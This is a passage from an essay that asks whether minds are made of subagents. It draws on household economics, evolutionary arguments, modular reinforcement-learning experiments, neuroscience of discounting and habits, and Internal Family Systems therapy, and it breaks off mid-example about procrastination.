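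Suppose instead that a careful study found one person whose purchases broke symmetry and fitted the couple's pattern. This would rule out a single fixed utility function, but it would not establish that two agents were bargaining inside the person. The mathematics requires only that some quantity μ depends on prices and affects what the person wants. μ is the balance of influence in a couple, but it could be a mood in an individual. Someone who worries about money when petrol is expensive, and buys less beer when she is worried, could produce a matrix of rank one without having a second agent inside her.

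The rank sets a minimum number of members, but only if the person has members at all. Three efficient members have two independent balances of influence between them, so they can add a matrix of rank two, and k members can add one of rank k − 1. A person whose responses required rank two therefore could not be an efficient committee of two with fixed preferences. An inner committee that bargained inefficiently could fail the test altogether.

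Preference reversals are ambiguous in the same way. The couple who took the $100 were two people, each with consistent preferences, but one person with a discount curve of the same shape would have made the same choices. Adams and colleagues had good reason to prefer the first explanation because they knew their households contained more than one person. Nobody has comparable evidence about how many deciders there are in the student's mind.

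An experimenter could still try to change the balance directly. For couples, economists look for factors that change each partner's say without changing what either wants or what the couple can afford, such as who earns a given share of the income. If the couple decides efficiently, any two such factors must alter purchases in the same proportions. If one moves twice as much money from beer to books as from beer to clothes, so must the other. For an individual, remembering seven digits and missing a night's sleep might work the same way. If they changed her choices about food, work and spending in clearly different proportions, they could not both be changing only the relative weight of the same two sets of wants. If the proportions matched, her behaviour would fit a planner and a sleeper whose relative strength varies, but it would fit equally well a single evaluator that gives more or less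 weight to the future. To tell which, one would have to look inside her brain to see whether it computes two valuations or one.

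## Whether evolution or training would build subagents

Choices alone couldn't show whether the student's brain computes one valuation or two. But her brain also has a history, and evolution may reach some designs much more easily than others. Wentworth relied on this idea in 2019 when he tried to get from behaviour to architecture. In his reply to the commenter on *Why Subagents?*, he argued roughly as follows:

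1. An animal with cyclic preferences throws away resources, so natural selection works against it.
2. A design made of subagents never wastes resources in this way. Most mutations just turn it into a different set of subagents, which doesn't waste them either.
3. Other designs avoid the waste only if they happen to behave like some set of subagents, and a single mutation will probably spoil the match.
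4. Evolution can therefore improve a subagent design in small steps that all work, while other designs keep breaking.
5. So behaviour that looks like the work of subagents will rarely evolve without them.

### Testing the steps

The third step is true of some designs. Suppose an animal stores its preference between every two foods separately. Ten foods make 45 pairs. If the preferences start as a consistent ranking and a mutation reverses one pair, a cycle appears unless the two foods were next to each other in the ranking. Only nine pairs are adjacent, so 36 of the 45 possible reversals create a cycle.

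The obvious alternative to a committee is a single evaluator that gives every food one score and picks the highest. A mutation may make it overrate sugar, but its preferences still can't form a cycle, because each food has only one score. If Wentworth counts this evaluator as a committee of one, his argument gives no reason to expect committees with more members. A single evaluator can also have the same gaps in its preferences as a committee, like the pizza eater who disliked the nuisance of swapping.

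The second step depends on how the subagents make decisions. Suppose three members rank three options abc, bca and cab, and decide by majority. They will choose a over b, b over c and c over a, by two votes to one each time. Taking turns has the same problem. If the planner sets the alarm every night and the sleeper turns it off every morning, they waste effort undoing each other's work, even though each has consistent preferences.

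Only the veto rule gives the protection against cycles that Wentworth needs. Under that rule, one member with a strict, consistent ranking is enough to prevent cycles, however inconsistent the other members' rankings are.

But each new member also adds a veto. Ten members with random rankings would all approve a given swap about once in a thousand times. An animal run by such a committee would never trade in circles, but it might starve because a member vetoed a switch to better food, and natural selection acts against missing meals as well as wasting them.

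Selection can act only on cyclic preferences that the animal's surroundings expose. A bird might prefer worms to beetles, beetles to seeds and seeds to worms, and lose nothing if it never meets them in an order that makes it switch from one to the next in a circle.

Even if all the steps held, they would establish less than Wentworth wanted, because a committee member in his theorem only has to rank options. Something that ranks options but never looks for new ways to get them is a module rather than a subagent.

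### One reward for many needs

Animals have several needs, which is a better reason to expect several subagents. But *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews a theory in which a single learner can look after many needs at once. The learner uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to get more reward. Each bodily variable, such as water or temperature, has an ideal level called a set point. The animal's drive is its overall distance from all the set points, and its reward is the reduction in that distance.

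For example, an animal that is 3 units short of water and 4 short of food has a drive of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Eating 4 units of food reduces the drive to 3, for a reward of 2. If the animal weren't thirsty, the same meal would reduce its drive from 4 to 0 and earn a reward of 4, so thirst halves the meal's reward. One formula in one learner produces this effect, though it looks like a thirsty part interfering with a hungry one. If later rewards count for less, maximising this reward over time also provably keeps the total deviation from the set points as small as possible.

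Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue on evolutionary grounds that a single reward can't capture an animal's goals. They concede that having many drives doesn't prove this, because one function can combine the drives even if their weights change with circumstances. They object instead that bodily variables have lethal limits. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food at a 4% risk of death, staying home brings neither food nor risk, and the animal must keep its risk to at most 2%. It should forage half the time. No single reward makes that better than both always foraging and always staying home, because foraging half the time earns the average of the two. This is a good argument against a single reward, but it doesn't support the existence of several agents, because one agent can obey a limit.

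### Four learners against one

Even if one learner could do the job in principle, several might learn it faster. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared the two designs in a simulated grid with four resources. The resources never ran out, and each was concentrated around its own spot. The agent had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. Moving to a square raised each level by the amount of its resource there. The agent's input was its own levels and a three-by-three patch of the grid, and it had 30,000 steps to learn.

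One version was a single neural network trained on a combined reward of the kind just described. The other had four smaller networks, with about the same total number of adjustable parameters. All four received the same information, but each was rewarded for only one of the levels. Each network estimated how much reward would follow from every possible move, and the agent took the move with the highest total. If the food network gave 5 to left and 1 to right, and the water network gave 2 to left and 4 to right, left would total 7 and right 5, so the agent would go left.

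Learning agents usually need a period of random moves at the start to explore their environment. The single network did better as Dulberg and colleagues lengthened this period towards 10,000 steps. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks with almost no random moves. This is probably because whenever one of its networks wins the vote, the agent goes somewhere the other networks would not have chosen, and they learn from it.

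In another test, halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

The experimenters chose the discount rate that suited the single network best and gave the modular agent the same one, so the comparison was fair to the single network. But that rate halved the value of a reward with each step of delay, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of an immediate one. The needs were also independent, so eating never affected thirst. The team's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without prompting and coped better with changing worlds, and they still maintained their levels well as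 the number of conflicting needs grew.

These networks come close to being subagents. Each has its own goal and its own learned estimates, and could learn a new route if its resource moved. An experimenter could also retrain one without changing the others. But each network only outputs numbers and has no representation of the others, so they can't bargain.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires separate learners. The 2022 experiment separated both the rewards and the networks, but a single network with four outputs, one for each need, might do as well. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of separate values alone, using a model that learns one value for each kind of reward and adds them up, weighted by current needs. The total equals what a learner with one combined reward would compute if needs never changed, but the model adapts immediately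 when they do.

Suppose an animal values one place at 6 for food and 2 for water, and another at 1 for food and 5 for water. If it needs food and water equally, it prefers the first place, by 8 to 6. If it has just eaten and is only thirsty, it prefers the second, by 5 to 2, without any new learning. Rats did something similar in an experiment that Millidge and colleagues cite. They learned that one lever meant sugar juice and another meant disgustingly salty water. When experimenters deprived them of salt for the first time, they immediately approached the salt lever. This is evidence that the rats had separate values for different needs, but a single agent could hold all of those values.

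Adding up votes can also lead a collection of sensible parts to waste resources, even without a cycle. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes the method as a divide-and-conquer approximation, in which each module's estimates assume that the module follows its own policy. For example, an agent might face a fork where left leads to 10 units of food, right leads to 10 units of water, and the middle path leads to another fork with 9 units of either. Each module values the middle path at 9, because its estimate assumes that it will control the choice at the next fork. The middle path wins with 18 votes, so the agent gets 9 units instead of 10.

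### Ngo's coalitions

Dulberg's model simply adds its networks' votes together. In 2025, Richard Ngo argued that capable minds would need a more political arrangement. In his proposal, coalitional agency, agents consist of subagents that compete and cooperate, and those subagents may have subagents of their own.

He thinks merging the parts into a single utility function, as the contracts between John and David nearly did, is too inflexible. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies, under plausible assumptions, that the merged agent must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to the amount they get. Whoever has more weight gets every cake. If their weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and a tiny bribe could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin for control, but the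 loser would then want to break the deal.

Parts might also lie about what they want, so Ngo expects rational parts to agree on procedures that reward honesty, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses. For a whole mind, he suggests prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for plans and voting for values. He describes the theory as vague and tentative.

One critic replied that Alice and Bob should agree to let the merged agent give cake to whichever of them is easier to supply. Either might get nothing, but both would expect more cake on average. Ngo answered that such a deal encourages them to misrepresent how hard they are to supply, and to defect once they learn that they will get nothing.

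The inflexibility also depends heavily on the example. If Alice and Bob each value n cakes at √n, maximising the equally weighted sum of their utilities splits 100 cakes evenly and gives each a utility of about 7.1. Tossing a coin for all the cakes gives each an expected utility of 5.

Another critic thought coalitions were unstable, because the members could pick a leader at random and then behave like a single utility maximiser. Ngo replied that this would be far from the best deal available, which is right if the members value cake as in the second example. He agreed that coalitions can collapse, much as countries fall into dictatorship, but thought that the ones that collapsed would tend to lose out to stable ones.

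The same critic compared a well-run coalition to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that looks like a single jellyfish. Its members cooperate so closely that they have become like gears in a machine. He also pointed out that chess programs can play well with one search procedure and one fixed way of scoring positions. Ngo replied that few real problems allow such exact calculation, and that in messier situations it helps to have a part that can object to a clever plan even if it can't say where the plan goes wrong. That seems true, but a part can provide this kind of check without having goals of its own. A low reading on a fuel gauge, for example, can be enough to rule out a pilot's clever route.

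Whether parts of a mind need incentives for honesty depends on what shaped them. The food network in Dulberg's agent would win nearly every vote if it multiplied its estimates by ten, but training prevents this by correcting the estimates towards the rewards that follow. Evolution also gives parts of one brain little reason to cheat each other, since they share their genes and die together. Ngo's theory becomes much more plausible if learning rewards a part for winning. He expects any goal that can learn from experience to develop ways of winning conflicts with other goals. This could happen if each success strengthened whichever part had been in control, because a part that exaggerated would be in control more often.

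### Growing the parts instead of installing them

Dulberg and colleagues built four networks into their agent, so their results don't show that an undivided learner would develop such parts. *Selection processes for subagents*, an admittedly rough forum post, suggests several ways this could happen. An animal facing a predator may have to prepare both to fight and to flee before it knows how strong the predator is, so pressure for speed might duplicate its planning machinery. Separate circuits for feeding and hiding might also survive mutations better, because damage to one would spare the other. Or a brain that simulates other people to predict them might start using those simulations to guide its own behaviour.

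These are reasonable guesses, but the first would produce two planners with the same goal, survival. A commenter on the post offered a simpler source of conflict. People can't hold a whole future in mind, so they attend to one aspect at a time, and one aspect of a future can attract them while another repels them. A single agent with limited attention would then seem divided.

Mathematics can sometimes show that good performance requires a certain internal structure. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) starts with an agent choosing between two bets, one with an 80% chance of success and one with a 20% chance. If the agent picks the worse bet 4% of the time, it succeeds 77.6% of the time, which is 3% below the best possible rate of 80%. So an agent that always stays within 3% of the best rate on bets like these picks the worse one at most 4% of the time. To do that well in many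 situations, the agent must have a memory that distinguishes the situations that call for different bets.

Nayebi also proves that tasks which fall into separate blocks select for what he calls informational modularity. But the results apply only to distinctions that the tasks test, and keeping information separate doesn't require separate goals. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* describes networks that benefited from modularity without having rival goals. They were better than undivided networks at judging whether to rely on observation or prediction, and at handling unfamiliar navigation tasks. The undivided networks still lagged behind after ten times the usual training.

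Evidence about origins matters most when behaviour can't distinguish two designs. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the behaviour = odds before × (chance of the behaviour with subagents ÷ chance of it without).

If the behaviour is equally likely with or without subagents, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The answer then depends on what we know about how the system evolved or was trained. To estimate the odds from training, researchers could train many undivided networks in worlds with several needs and look inside them for separate goal-directed parts. If three in four developed such parts, odds of three to one would be a reasonable starting point for similar networks, though less so for brains. None of the simulations discussed here gives such a figure.

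Separate learners did well in Dulberg's first grid world when satisfying one need left the others unchanged. This suggests looking for subagents among needs that can be satisfied independently. Hunger and thirst come closer to this than the student's wishes to work and to sleep. A tired student works badly, so even a planner that cared only about work would have a reason to let her sleep.

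## Rival valuation and control systems in the brain

Brain scans might show whether the student's brain computes one valuation or two. Neuroscientists have looked for rival valuations with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in each brain region indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Others divide the brain into a system that plans and a system that repeats whatever worked before. Either division could give the student something like a planner and a sleeper, provided the parts are agents.

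### An impatient system and a patient one

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen took a formula from economics and looked for its two parameters in the brain. The formula approximates hyperbolic discounting. A reward u has its full value if it is immediate, but is worth only

β · δᵗ · u

after a delay of t. Here δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, while β, which is below 1, penalises all delayed rewards equally. Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is so close to 1 that a single day makes no difference. Then $10 today beats $11 tomorrow, which is worth only $8.80. If both payments are a year away, the penalty applies to both and the person prefers the $11.

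McClure's team suggested that β reflects limbic regions, which respond to rewards and receive many signals from dopamine cells, and that δ reflects the lateral prefrontal cortex and connected areas, which handle abstract calculation. They scanned the brains of 14 people choosing between a smaller sum of money and a larger one that came at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the dates from the same day to six weeks later. Each person received the money from one of their choices.

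If the hypothesis was right, limbic regions should respond more when one option was available that day, while lateral regions should respond to every choice alike. As predicted, the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex were more active when money was available immediately, while lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were active whatever the delay. The lateral regions were also more active for difficult choices. When people could have had money that day but chose to wait, the lateral regions were more active than the limbic ones. In *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (2007), McClure, Ericson and colleagues extended the findings to thirsty people choosing between small drinks a few minutes apart.

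But Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007) pointed out in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* that a region that computed a single overall value would also be more active when someone could have money immediately, because immediate money is worth more to them. McClure's team had tried to rule this out by estimating the value of each choice and removing its effect from the data. Their estimate assumed a constant discount rate of 7.5% a week, though, which understates how much more people who discount hyperbolically value immediate money. Some of the effect of that extra value would have stayed in the data, where it could look like the activity of a separate impatient system.

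### One value at every delay

A better test is whether any brain region discounts the future more steeply than the person does. Kable and Glimcher (2007) ran this test in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*. Ten people each made hundreds of choices between $20 immediately and a larger sum six hours to six months later. The experimenters loaded the money onto a debit card on the promised date. They calculated each person's discount curve from these choices and found that the most impatient person's discount constant was more than ten times the most patient person's.

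Someone who is indifferent between $20 now and $40 in 50 days values the delayed $40 at $20. A brain region that carries the value guiding her choices should respond to the delayed $40 as if it were worth $20. An impatient region should respond as if it were worth much less, perhaps $8, and a patient region as if it were worth much more, perhaps $32. Kable and Glimcher found that activity in the regions McClure's team had called impatient followed the value implied by each person's own choices. No region they examined had a steeper or shallower discount curve than those choices implied. Glimcher and colleagues concluded that they had found no evidence of "separable neural agents".

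Ten people is a small sample, and fMRI averages over so many neurons that it could miss two intermingled populations with different discount rates. But McClure's team had claimed that the two systems occupy different regions, and the results count against that claim.

A second experiment was a problem for both sides. Glimcher and colleagues mixed the original choices with others that had 60 days added to both delays. According to the usual hyperbolic formula, this should make people more patient. For someone who values $40 in 50 days the same as $20 now, the constant k is 0.02. With 60 days added, the $20 is worth 20/2.2 = $9.09, and about $29 at 110 days should match it, since 29.09/3.2 = 9.09. In fact, people were as impatient as before, so this person would still have wanted about $40. People seemed to want money as soon as possible, even when the earliest they could get it was in two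 months.

An impatient self that responds only to immediate rewards can't explain this, since none of these rewards was immediate. The result also makes preference reversals harder to understand. Someone who always measured delays from the earliest payment on offer would make the same choice however far away both payments were, so she would never switch from the $100 to the $50 as the date approached.

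### Dieters and a shared value signal

Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, asked how self-control could work if there is only one valuation. They scanned 37 dieters, who first rated 50 foods for taste and for health. Each dieter then chose between each food and a reference food they had rated neutral on both, knowing they would have to eat what they picked in one of the choices. From these choices, the experimenters classed 19 dieters as self-controllers, who mostly refused tasty but unhealthy food, and 18 as non-self-controllers, who chose by taste alone.

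On the two-system account, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region high on the side of the frontal lobe, should compute a patient value of its own that reflects health. Hare and colleagues predicted instead that it would adjust a value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe. A simple version of their idea is

value = taste + w · health,

where self-control raises the weight w. Suppose a slice of cake scores 2 for taste and −2 for health, and the neutral food scores 0. With w at 0 the cake is worth 2 and the dieter eats it, while with w at 1.5 it is worth −1 and the dieter refuses. Nothing in this formula wants health in opposition to something else that wants cake.

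Activity in the ventromedial region followed how much people wanted each food, whether or not they exercised self-control. It reflected both taste and health in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral region was more active when people successfully resisted temptation, but its activity didn't follow the health ratings, as it should have if it contained a rival valuation. The experimenters found no direct link between the two regions, only an indirect one through a third.

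The evidence for a shared value signal has held up better than the evidence for the controller thought to adjust it. In *Can we have a second helping?*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands, using a preregistered plan. Only six participants met the original definition of a self-controller, so the researchers used a looser one, which 15 met. Activity in the ventromedial region again tracked how much people wanted each food. It also tracked how healthy the food was in the self-controllers and not in the others, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

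When resisting temptation, self-controllers showed no more activity in the dorsolateral region than the others did. Scholz and colleagues could reproduce part of the original result by using only the most responsive point in each person's dorsolateral region. But the same method produced a "self-control" effect in white matter, which consists mainly of nerve fibres and should not show one. With thousands of points to choose from, some will show almost any effect by chance. The dorsolateral effect disappeared when the team averaged over the whole region. Evidence for a connection between the two regions was mixed, and appeared only when the team included everyone who had shown any self-control.

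### The dispute since then

*Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (Gell, Langner and colleagues, 2024) pooled 72 brain-scanning experiments on delayed rewards, drawn from 46 studies. The regions associated with impulsive choices largely overlapped with those that track subjective value. Patient choices were not consistently associated with any region, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. An earlier pooled analysis had linked patient choices to that region, but it included only seven studies, which Gell and colleagues consider too few for a stable result.

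*A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (2026) found its most consistent results for subjective value. In the striatum, 62.5% of the relevant studies reported a peak of activity within a centimetre of the same point. The effect of immediacy was concentrated in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which also responds to subjective value. One would expect this if immediacy were one of the things that make a reward valuable, rather than being processed by a separate system.

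Some findings still suggest that the brain responds specially to immediate rewards. In *Delay discounting without decision-making* (2015), people classified rewards without choosing between them. Activity in their medial prefrontal cortex and striatum didn't differ between delays of 10 and 100 days, much as McClure's team had found with shorter delays. But the participants had no reason to care about the difference and may have ignored it. *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards* (2026) also defends two systems. It interprets electrical recordings from the scalp as showing an intuitive system that favours the earlier reward and an analytic one that favours the later. But signs of effort during patient choices don't establish that there are two systems, since a single system might need more effort to work out the value of a distant reward.

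Brain activity that correlates with a calculated value doesn't prove that the brain calculates that value. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* (2024) points out that earlier studies had not checked whether other models of choice would fit the activity better. Still, most of the evidence now favours a shared valuation that takes many considerations into account. Even if McClure's team had been right, they would have found only an impatient module. To show that it was an agent, they would also have had to show that it looks for new ways to get immediate rewards when the old ways fail.

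### Cached values and planning

The other proposed division concerns how the brain decides what to do. One way is to keep a running score for each action, which rises when the action pays and falls when it doesn't. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, call such scores cached values. Learning of this kind is model-free, because it needs no model of how the world works. After each attempt, the learner updates the score Q of the action it took:

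new Q = Q + α · (r − Q),

where r is the reward and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the learner adjusts. The difference r − Q is the prediction error. If pressing a button has a score of 0.5, α is 0.4 and the press wins a reward of 1, the new score is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. The learner doesn't record what the reward was or why the press produced it.

A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and works out an action's value when choosing. This takes more effort but lets the learner use new information immediately. A commuter who hears that a bridge is closed can plan another route before setting off, whereas if she relied on cached values she would keep going to the bridge until she had been turned back a few times.

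In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain uses both planning and cached values, and follows whichever is less uncertain. Planning makes good use of limited experience but introduces errors, because long chains of reasoning require shortcuts. Cached values are unreliable at first and improve with practice. Suppose planning is typically off by 0.1, and the cached value is an average of n attempts, each with an even chance of winning 1 or nothing. The cached value is then typically off by 0.5/√n, which is 0.25 after four attempts and 0.05 after a hundred. The brain should therefore follow planning for the first 25 attempts and the cached value after that.

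This proposal explains how an action could turn into a habit, but it doesn't describe two agents with rival aims. Both methods estimate the same thing, how much reward an action will bring, and when their estimates differ, the brain follows the more reliable one. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) goes further and models both kinds of behaviour with a single principle that favours simple rules where they work.

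### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that measures how much people use each method, because the methods lead to different choices. A participant first chooses left or right. Left leads to a pink screen seven times in ten and a blue one otherwise, and right does the reverse. On the second screen the participant chooses again and may win a reward. The chances of winning drift over time, so participants have to keep learning.

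Suppose every value starts at 0.5, α is 0.4 and, for simplicity, each second screen has one value. The participant chooses left, arrives at the blue screen, which is unusual after that choice, and wins.

- Model-free: left led to a reward, so its score rises to 0.7, while right stays at 0.5. The learner chooses left again.
- Model-based: the win raises the value of the blue screen to 0.7. Left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. The planner switches to right, the better way to reach blue.

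Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both influences, and others have often found the same. Researchers usually describe the mixture with a weight, which is 1 for pure planning and 0 for pure reliance on cached values. The weight averaged 0.63 in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), a study of people with alcohol use disorder. In the example, someone with that weight would value left at 0.61 and right at 0.59, and would be nearly undecided.

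Brain scans in the 2011 experiment showed that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices. This was surprising because neuroscientists had thought the activity reflected the prediction errors of a model-free learner. Daw and colleagues considered the result a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner. The brain might still compute the two values separately and combine them before they reach the striatum, but the striatum itself no longer seemed to belong to the model-free system alone.

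Later work has also questioned whether the choices show two systems. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022), the original task gave people little incentive to plan, so some might have planned only part of the time to save effort. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) shows that fairly small changes to the task's structure alter the pattern of choices each strategy produces, so that a learner with no model can even produce the pattern that researchers take as a sign of planning. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received fuller instructions planned nearly all the time. They also showed that a planner who misunderstands the task can look like someone using a mixture of the two methods.

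A participant might also plan two choices as a single move. Suppose she goes left, reaches the blue screen, picks the upper symbol and wins. She may then decide to repeat "left, then upper" as a whole, and an observer who looks only at her first choice will attribute it to a cached value. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reports two experiments designed to separate these explanations, which found evidence that people both use cached values and plan in sequences. So cached values probably do influence human choices, but the usual mixture of 0.63 does not measure the relative strength of two parts of the brain.

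### When the reward becomes worthless

Outcome devaluation is a more direct test of whether an action serves a goal. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. With the lever removed, the experimenter then makes the food worthless to the rat, by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats that food. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

Suppose the rat has learned that a press brings food four times in five, and food was worth 1. A planner multiplies the chance of food by what food is worth now, gets 0.8 × 0 = 0, and stops pressing. A rat acting from habit keeps pressing, because no press has yet had a disappointing result and the cached value of pressing is still 0.8. The test must withhold the food because, if each press delivered the now-worthless food, an α of 0.4 would reduce the cached value to 0.48 after one press and 0.29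 after two, and the habit would soon stop as well.

Rats show both patterns. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that they pressed less for devalued food after 100 rewarded presses, but not after 500. Damage to different brain areas can remove either pattern and leave the other. In an experiment that Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau published in 2003, rats with damage to one area of the medial prefrontal cortex kept pressing for devalued food even after little training, while rats with damage to a neighbouring area stopped even after long training. This kind of evidence was missing for the student's planner and sleeper.

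Habits have been much harder to produce in people. One early study reported that long training made people insensitive to devaluation, but several teams could not replicate it. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) described their own five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory. People certainly have habits outside the laboratory, so perhaps an hour or a few days of pressing buttons isn't enough to form one, or participants pay too much attention to what they are doing.

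Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game that people could play on their own phones whenever they liked. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. Surprisingly, the most engaged players, who got the most practice and rewards, were more likely to stop when the reward lost its value. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a way to produce inflexible responses in about an hour. The experimenters had to exclude roughly half of the participants in one version and 30% in another, and have yet to check whether the responses resemble real-life habits.

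The phone study also compared habits with the two methods of learning. People who relied more on model-free learning tended to be goal-directed rather than habitual after devaluation, contrary to the common view. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it gives a reason not to treat a cached value and a habit as the same thing.

### Which parts pass?

A habit controller lacks one of the marks of an agent, because it keeps the animal pressing the lever when pressing no longer gets the animal anything it wants. This changes only after enough presses with poor results have lowered the controller's score for pressing. It also doesn't have much of a goal, since a score of 0.8 for pressing contains nothing about food. It does have its own information, and at least in rats it seems to have a causal role that experimenters can remove separately. It is therefore a module with its own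 effect on behaviour, and that effect can go against what the animal wants even though the module has no wants.

An animal can pass the test without planning. A learner like the one in Millidge's model, which weights separate values by current needs, would stop pressing the lever as soon as the animal was full, even without representing what the lever does. Such a learner would have more difficulty if illness devalued one particular food, because it would need a separate value for that food.

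The planner does better because it stops pressing the lever when the food becomes worthless, and if the lever broke, it could use its model to find another way to get food. But it pursues whatever the animal currently wants, so it lacks the separate goal that a subagent needs. A rat with a planner and a habit controller is more like one agent with a routine that is hard to change than two competing agents.

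An experimenter could apply the same test to the student's hand as it reaches for the phone at six. The student would sleep for ten hours beforehand, so that more sleep is worth nothing to her. If her hand still turns off the alarm and she then lies there wide awake, the movement was a habit. If she leaves the alarm alone and gets up, something in her had been turning it off in order to sleep. That might be a subagent that wants sleep, but a single planner serving both her wants would also stop pursuing a reward that had become worthless. Devaluation can therefore show that a part is not an agent, but it can't show that a person contains two agents.

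## Parts in psychotherapy and the workspace model

Psychotherapists look for subagents more directly, by asking them questions. In Internal Family Systems (IFS), a client who drinks too much might ask the part of her that drinks what it fears would happen if it stopped. The American family therapist Richard Schwartz has been developing the method for about forty years. By 2022 more than 12,000 clinicians had trained in it, according to *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz et al., 2025).

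Schwartz described the origins of Internal Family Systems therapy in *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, an interview with Kseib (2021). He had treated 30 adolescents with bulimia together with their families, and the results disappointed him. When he asked clients what kept them bingeing, they talked about their parts. A part might attack a client and call her names whenever something went wrong at home. He worried at first that these clients had multiple personality disorder, but came to believe that everyone has parts and that these parts behave much like children in a family.

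### Exiles, managers and firefighters

Schwartz names parts after the roles that painful experiences have forced on them:

- Exiles carry the pain itself, such as a child's terror or sense of worthlessness. Other parts try to keep them out of awareness.
- Managers arrange the person's life so that nothing stirs up an exile. One might keep her from asking anyone out, in case they reject her.
- Firefighters take over when an exile has been stirred up anyway. They numb or distract her, for instance with drink, whatever the damage.

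Schwartz also describes a Self, distinct from the parts, that is calm, curious and compassionate, and he thinks no trauma can damage it. A therapist helps the client to speak from the Self and ask the managers and firefighters for permission to approach an exile. The client then imagines returning to the original scene and looking after the hurt child. If this works, the exile gives up its old beliefs and its protectors can take on more useful roles.

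Richard Schwartz believes that parts literally exist. In Spirituality & Health's *No Bad Parts with Dr. Richard C. Schwartz*, he recalls thinking a colleague was naive for believing in parts, then deciding that she was right and parts are "very real". In *No Bad Parts*, he writes that we are all born with many sub-minds, and that what we call thinking is generally these sub-minds talking to each other and to us. He considers them the same kind of thing as the separate personalities in dissociative identity disorder.

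Parts like these would come close to being subagents. A manager has its own goal, to keep an exile quiet, and the client may not share it. It also has its own information, since Schwartz says many parts don't know that the client has grown up. Healing one part should change some of her behaviour and leave the rest alone. But parts may fail to meet the requirement that an agent change its means when they fail. Schwartz says that parts are often frozen at the time of the injury and keep doing whatever they did then, even when it no longer helps.

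### Sotala's robot

The researcher Kaj Sotala dismissed IFS as nonsense before trying it and finding it useful. Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) shows how something similar could arise in a machine. He imagines a robot that must learn to avoid disasters without having too many of them. It contains several processes:

- A fear model remembers what led up to a past disaster, and raises the alarm when it detects something similar. This is the robot's exile.
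- A manager learns which situations set off the fear model, and steers the robot away from them in advance.
- A firefighter tries to shut down the fear once it has started.
- A planner proposes whatever it expects to bring the most reward.
- A narrator describes the robot's actions afterwards as the work of a single agent.

These processes can't observe each other directly. They communicate through a global workspace, an idea Sotala takes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, many specialised brain processes run at once outside awareness, and a shared system broadcasts one piece of information at a time to all of them. The person is conscious of whatever is being broadcast.

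In Sotala's robot, each process votes for a content to enter the workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to cook. At every step the robot picks one content at random, with probability proportional to its votes. It carries out an intention only if that intention stays in the workspace for several steps, so a process can block an action just by voting for something else.

Sotala suggests that the Self is the state the mind returns to when no fear model or protector has taken priority, so the model needs no separate process for it. This view would explain why clients reach the Self by setting their parts aside one after another.

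### How an essay doesn't get written

Sotala suspects that much procrastination comes from overactive managers. Suppose the student has an essay due on Friday. With invented numbers, the model works like this:

1. When she was twelve, a teacher read one of her essays aloud and the class laughed. A fear model stored the episode.
2. Over the years, a manager learned that opening an unfinished essay tends to set off that fear.
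3. On Tuesday evening she notices the deadline in her diary. The planner casts 4 votes for opening the essay, and stray thoughts get 1.
4. The manager predicts fear and casts 15 votes for tidying the desk.
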